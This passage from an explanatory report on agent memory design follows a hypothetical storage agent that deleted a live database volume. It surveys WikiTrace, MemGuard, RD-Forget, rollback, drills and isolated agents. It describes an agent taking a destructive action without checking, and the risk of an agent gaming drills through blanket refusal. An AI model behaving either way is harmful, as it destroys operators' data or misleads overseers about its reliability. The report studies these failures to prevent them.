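WikiTrace, a system that researchers have tested, is a closer counterpart to the habit of distrusting simple explanations. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it links every lesson to the unedited trajectory and to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons in its input and is instructed to open the linked records if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. The storage agent's warning comes from a failed run, so these instructions would send the agent to the record of night 30.

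Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on household, science, crafting, customer service and app tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same lessons but no links. They also measured how often each agent failed tasks it could usually solve without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Usually solved tasks that the agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
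| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The agent without memory failed some of these tasks too, because its results vary from run to run.

In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that worked. The agent with links opened the record of a successful run, corrected the lesson and completed the task. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

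The links also helped when all the lessons came from failed runs. The agent's failure rate on usually solved tasks dropped from 9.3% to 7.1% in crafting, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% in the science tasks.

WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than lessons alone. Its memory was also small, holding at most three lessons from each of about 50 runs. At that rate, the storage agent could have 1,200 lessons after 400 nights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a memory too large to show in full would have to be searched, so the agent might again miss the one warning it needs.

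### Drills and scheduled tests

Airline pilots practice engine failures in simulators because few of them will experience one in flight. A drill gives them the experience without the damage. Accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure how many the drills prevent.

Engineers could drill the storage agent by putting a shared volume on the deletion list in a copy of the system. They could restore the agent to the same state before each run and repeat the drill hundreds of times, whereas a pilot would remember the last session.

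Random testing is a poor substitute for drills. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about rare failures of AI models, considers failures so unlikely that a billion random trials might not produce one. The storage agent's danger is less rare, but waiting for it to occur is still a slow way to test the agent. If the agent makes the check in all of 59 drills, its engineers can be 95% confident that it skips the check less than about 5% of the time. If a shared volume reached the real list once in 40 nights, they would need about six and a half years to observe 59 cases without drills.

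*Online Learning 2* describes a related theoretical idea, in which a learner can practice on examples from a separate distribution that gives more weight to situations likely to end in catastrophe. The learner has to guess this distribution, and the theory assumes that the guess contains a grain of truth. Drills depend on a similar assumption, because replaying known accidents does not prepare an agent for a danger that nobody has thought of.

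Parts of this approach exist. Anchor replays the original decision before it accepts a failure lesson. Lee and colleagues mention SkillOpt, a system that accepts a change to an agent's skills only after testing it on separate tasks. But those tasks are unlikely to include a rare failure unless somebody adds it. A developer would also have to repeat the test after later updates, since a rewrite can remove a lesson that worked when the agent wrote it. None of the studies covered here did this for a rare accident.

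Drills could also supply training data for agents that learn by changing their weights. However, replaying crashes more often did not clearly improve results in the early experiments with games and driving, so the case for using drills as tests is stronger.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 30 past accidents and 20 drills for each, testing each memory update would take 600 runs, for an agent that does one real job a night. The engineers could instead run all 600 only after a major change, such as a new model, and otherwise drill one accident each night, which would cover all 30 in a month.

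The agent should not store the drills as ordinary experience. If it did, most of its records would soon show a live volume on the deletion list, and it might conclude that this happens all the time.

### A protected record of failures

NASA's safety offices lacked authority and independent funding. An agent's stored safety lessons could have similar weaknesses if they have no effect on what the agent does and share limited space with other memories. NASA's experience shows how a weak safety office can fail, but not that a stronger one would have prevented the Columbia accident.

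A developer can start by keeping warnings in files that the agent can read but not change. WikiTrace gives agents such read-only access, although Lee and colleagues did not test whether the restriction itself helped. Read-only files are also simpler than an active supervisor, which can do harm. For example, Pythia's guiding agent worsened detection of the rarest symptom.

#### Storing everything but using only part of it

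Developers prune memories partly because irrelevant or outdated entries mislead the agent. An agent can avoid that problem without deleting anything by separating what it stores from what it uses. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) describe RD-Forget, which keeps every observation in an archive and builds a small selection for each question. If somebody changes jobs, RD-Forget leaves the old employer out of the selection for questions about the present but can include it for questions about the past.

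RD-Forget scored higher than ACE and ReasoningBank on three sets of questions with each of four models. Tests with one model showed which parts mattered most:

- Leaving outdated facts in the selection lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 percentage points.
- Hiding the question from the component that extracts the evidence lowered it by 12 to 18 points.

The drop after hiding the question suggests that a summary written in advance can omit information needed to answer a later question. This is another reason to keep the storage agent's raw logs. The archive would also preserve outdated facts that explain an old accident, such as which storage pool the live database used at the time.

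However, Li and Li tested only question answering, not actions in the world or lessons from failures. The system also has to reread the stored history for each new question, so a longer archive takes more computation to use.

#### Rejecting changes that contradict the record

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a gate compares each new memory with a set of protected core facts and rejects any memory that contradicts them. The system also keeps a log that it can add to but never edit, and regularly uses the log to correct its working memory.

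They argue that these corrections limit gradual distortion. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach Tε after T rewrites. If the system corrects its memory every N rewrites, and each correction leaves only a small error, the total stays at about Nε or less. For the storage agent, a correction every ten nights would limit the distortion on night 401 to about ten rewrites' worth, instead of 370.

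Lam and colleagues report no experiments on this design, which has two gaps for rare failures. The gate catches contradictions, but the vague version, "check volumes carefully," does not contradict the original warning, so it would pass. The design also filters out memories that the agent has not used for a long time, which could hide the warning unless the developer exempts it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict gate may reject legitimate changes.

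#### MemGuard and its audit of failure lessons

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps evaluating its lessons after storing them. When a task ends, a language model scores the run on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions worked and whether the experience would apply elsewhere. The system stores a summary of these scores with the lesson and later uses it to decide which lessons to retrieve, merge or archive.

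Warnings from failures go into a separate pool. For each task, the agent can receive up to five ordinary lessons, two summaries and two warnings. Ordinary lessons can't take the two places for warnings, so a long run of successes can't displace every warning. But two warnings might still have little influence beside seven other entries.

MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, it completed 58.4% of WebArena tasks, compared with 50.5% for ReasoningBank. Removing MemGuard's warnings lowered its results with Qwen3.5-Plus by 1.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the benchmark, so the warnings account for only a small part of its success.

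Its judge also seems more accurate than those in earlier tests of ReasoningBank. Checked against the benchmarks' own results, it accepted about 9% of failed tasks as complete. But it receives only the information the agent receives, such as error messages and confirmations, so it could still have rated the storage agent's thirtieth night a success. None of its four criteria measures harm, and the last could count against a warning that applies to one rare situation.

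The researchers also audited 200 entries that came from failed web tasks. They chose entries that showed signs of a problem, so the audit does not measure how common bad lessons are.

| Main problem with the entry | Entries | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Too general | 56 | 12 |
| Wrong cause of the failure | 44 | 8 |
| Wrong strategy | 36 | 5 |
| Outdated or in conflict with another entry | 36 | 2 |
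| Too specific | 28 | 4 |

MemGuard left 31 of the 200 entries active as warnings. It rejected, held back, merged or archived the other 169. It handled outdated entries best, leaving 6% active, compared with 21% of overly general ones.

The audit did not include valid warnings, so it doesn't show how many of them the same checks would remove. For rare failures, that number matters at least as much, because wrongly discarding a single warning can leave an agent with none.

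#### Restoring an earlier memory

Protected records are most useful if a developer can go back to them. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that research focuses more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback, the ability to undo changes to an agent's memory and their effects, the rarest capability. If a rewrite damaged the storage agent's warning, rollback could restore the previous night's memory, but not a volume the agent had deleted since then.

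### Keeping some agents outside the shared lessons

A company with many agents could imitate the slow adopters in March's simulation by giving a few agents separate memories or only the raw logs.

Suppose 20 copies of the storage agent work for the same company, and two of them do not use the shared lessons. A rewrite of those lessons then adds a rule that any volume idle for a week is safe to delete. Eighteen agents may follow the rule, but the other two still check before deleting. If all 20 receive the same deletion list, an engineer can see from the disagreement that something has changed. The two separate agents could also reveal excessive caution by safely deleting volumes that the others now leave alone.

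Under this arrangement, the separate agents miss useful shared lessons, and one that lacks a correct warning could cause the accident the warning was meant to prevent. They should therefore work in a copy of the system, or only propose actions. All 20 agents also run on the same model, so they may share blind spots. Using a different model for the separate agents might help.

The experiment with outdated software tests gives some support for keeping raw logs outside the shared lessons, because full records did less harm there than the agents' own notes. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this idea with agents and rare failures.

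### From accident to scheduled test

The storage agent could use several of these measures together. The design below is a proposal, since the published systems cover only parts of it.

1. **Relabel the run.** On the morning after the accident, a program compares the deleted volumes with the systems that had used them. It finds the live database, and an engineer changes the record of night 30 from a success to a failure.
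2. **Find the cause.** The engineers rebuild night 30 in a copy of the system. They discover that the program that made the deletion list checked only whether the test system used a volume.
3. **Write the rule.** They store a specific warning with its reason, its cost and a link to the original log.
4. **Protect it.** The agent can read the warning but not edit or delete it, and the warning has its own space in the model's input.
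5. **Show it when it applies.** The warning appears whenever the agent is about to delete a volume, whatever the task description says.
6. **Test it.** The engineers run drills after every memory rewrite and every change of model.

The stored warning might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| When it applies | Before deleting any volume |
| What to do | Look up every system that uses the volume; if the live database is one of them, keep the volume and report it |
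| Why | The deletion list covers only the test system |
| Frequency | One accident in the first 30 nights; update this and the count of near misses every month |
| Harm | A day of lost orders |
| Evidence | The full log of night 30 |
| When to review it | After any change to the storage system or the lookup tool |

Each drill would use two volumes that have been idle for a week, one that the live database needs and one that nothing uses. The agent would pass only if it kept the first and deleted the second.

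Suppose that on night 200, a rewrite adds a rule that says to delete everything on the list to the agent's ordinary memory. The protected warning is still there, but the new rule makes the agent skip the check 30% of the time. Ten drills have a 97% chance of catching at least one mistake. If they do, the engineers can restore the memory from night 199. If the agent skipped the check only 5% of the time, ten drills would have a 40% chance of catching a mistake.

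A program could also block every deletion until the lookup has run, so the check would no longer depend on the agent's memory. The stored warning would still be useful, because the next engineer could learn from it why the block exists.

#### False causes

The engineers might misidentify the cause. For example, they might notice that the deleted volume was unusually large and write a rule against deleting large volumes. That rule would pass a simple replay of night 30, because it would have prevented the accident.

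Varying the drill would expose the mistake. The agent should still stop when a small volume is in use by the live database, but not when a large volume is unused. The engineers could also use the link to the original log to reconsider the cause if a later near miss does not fit it.

#### Outdated warnings

The company might later move the live database to separate storage, which would make the check unnecessary. To confirm this, the engineers should find out whether a live volume can still reach the deletion list. A long period without accidents is not enough evidence, because a warning that works also produces one. If no live volume can reach the list, they can move the warning to the archive, where it will be available if the storage arrangement changes again.

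The lookup tool can also become outdated. After an update, it might report that a volume is unused even when the live database is using it. The agent would then follow the warning every night and still delete the wrong volume. Drills would reveal this only if they used the same version of the tool as the real job.

#### Excessive avoidance

The agent might pass the dangerous half of every drill by refusing to delete anything, so the drill also includes an unused volume. Engineers could also track how many unused volumes the agent leaves during its real work.

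Some unnecessary caution may be worth accepting. In the earlier example, the accident wasted an average of 25 minutes per night. If an engineer needs five minutes to deal with each false alarm, a warning that prevents every accident is worth keeping as long as it causes fewer than five false alarms a night. That calculation assumes that the engineer examines each one. After dismissing hundreds of false alarms, the engineer may become careless, as the agent might have without the warning, and approve the next deletion without looking.
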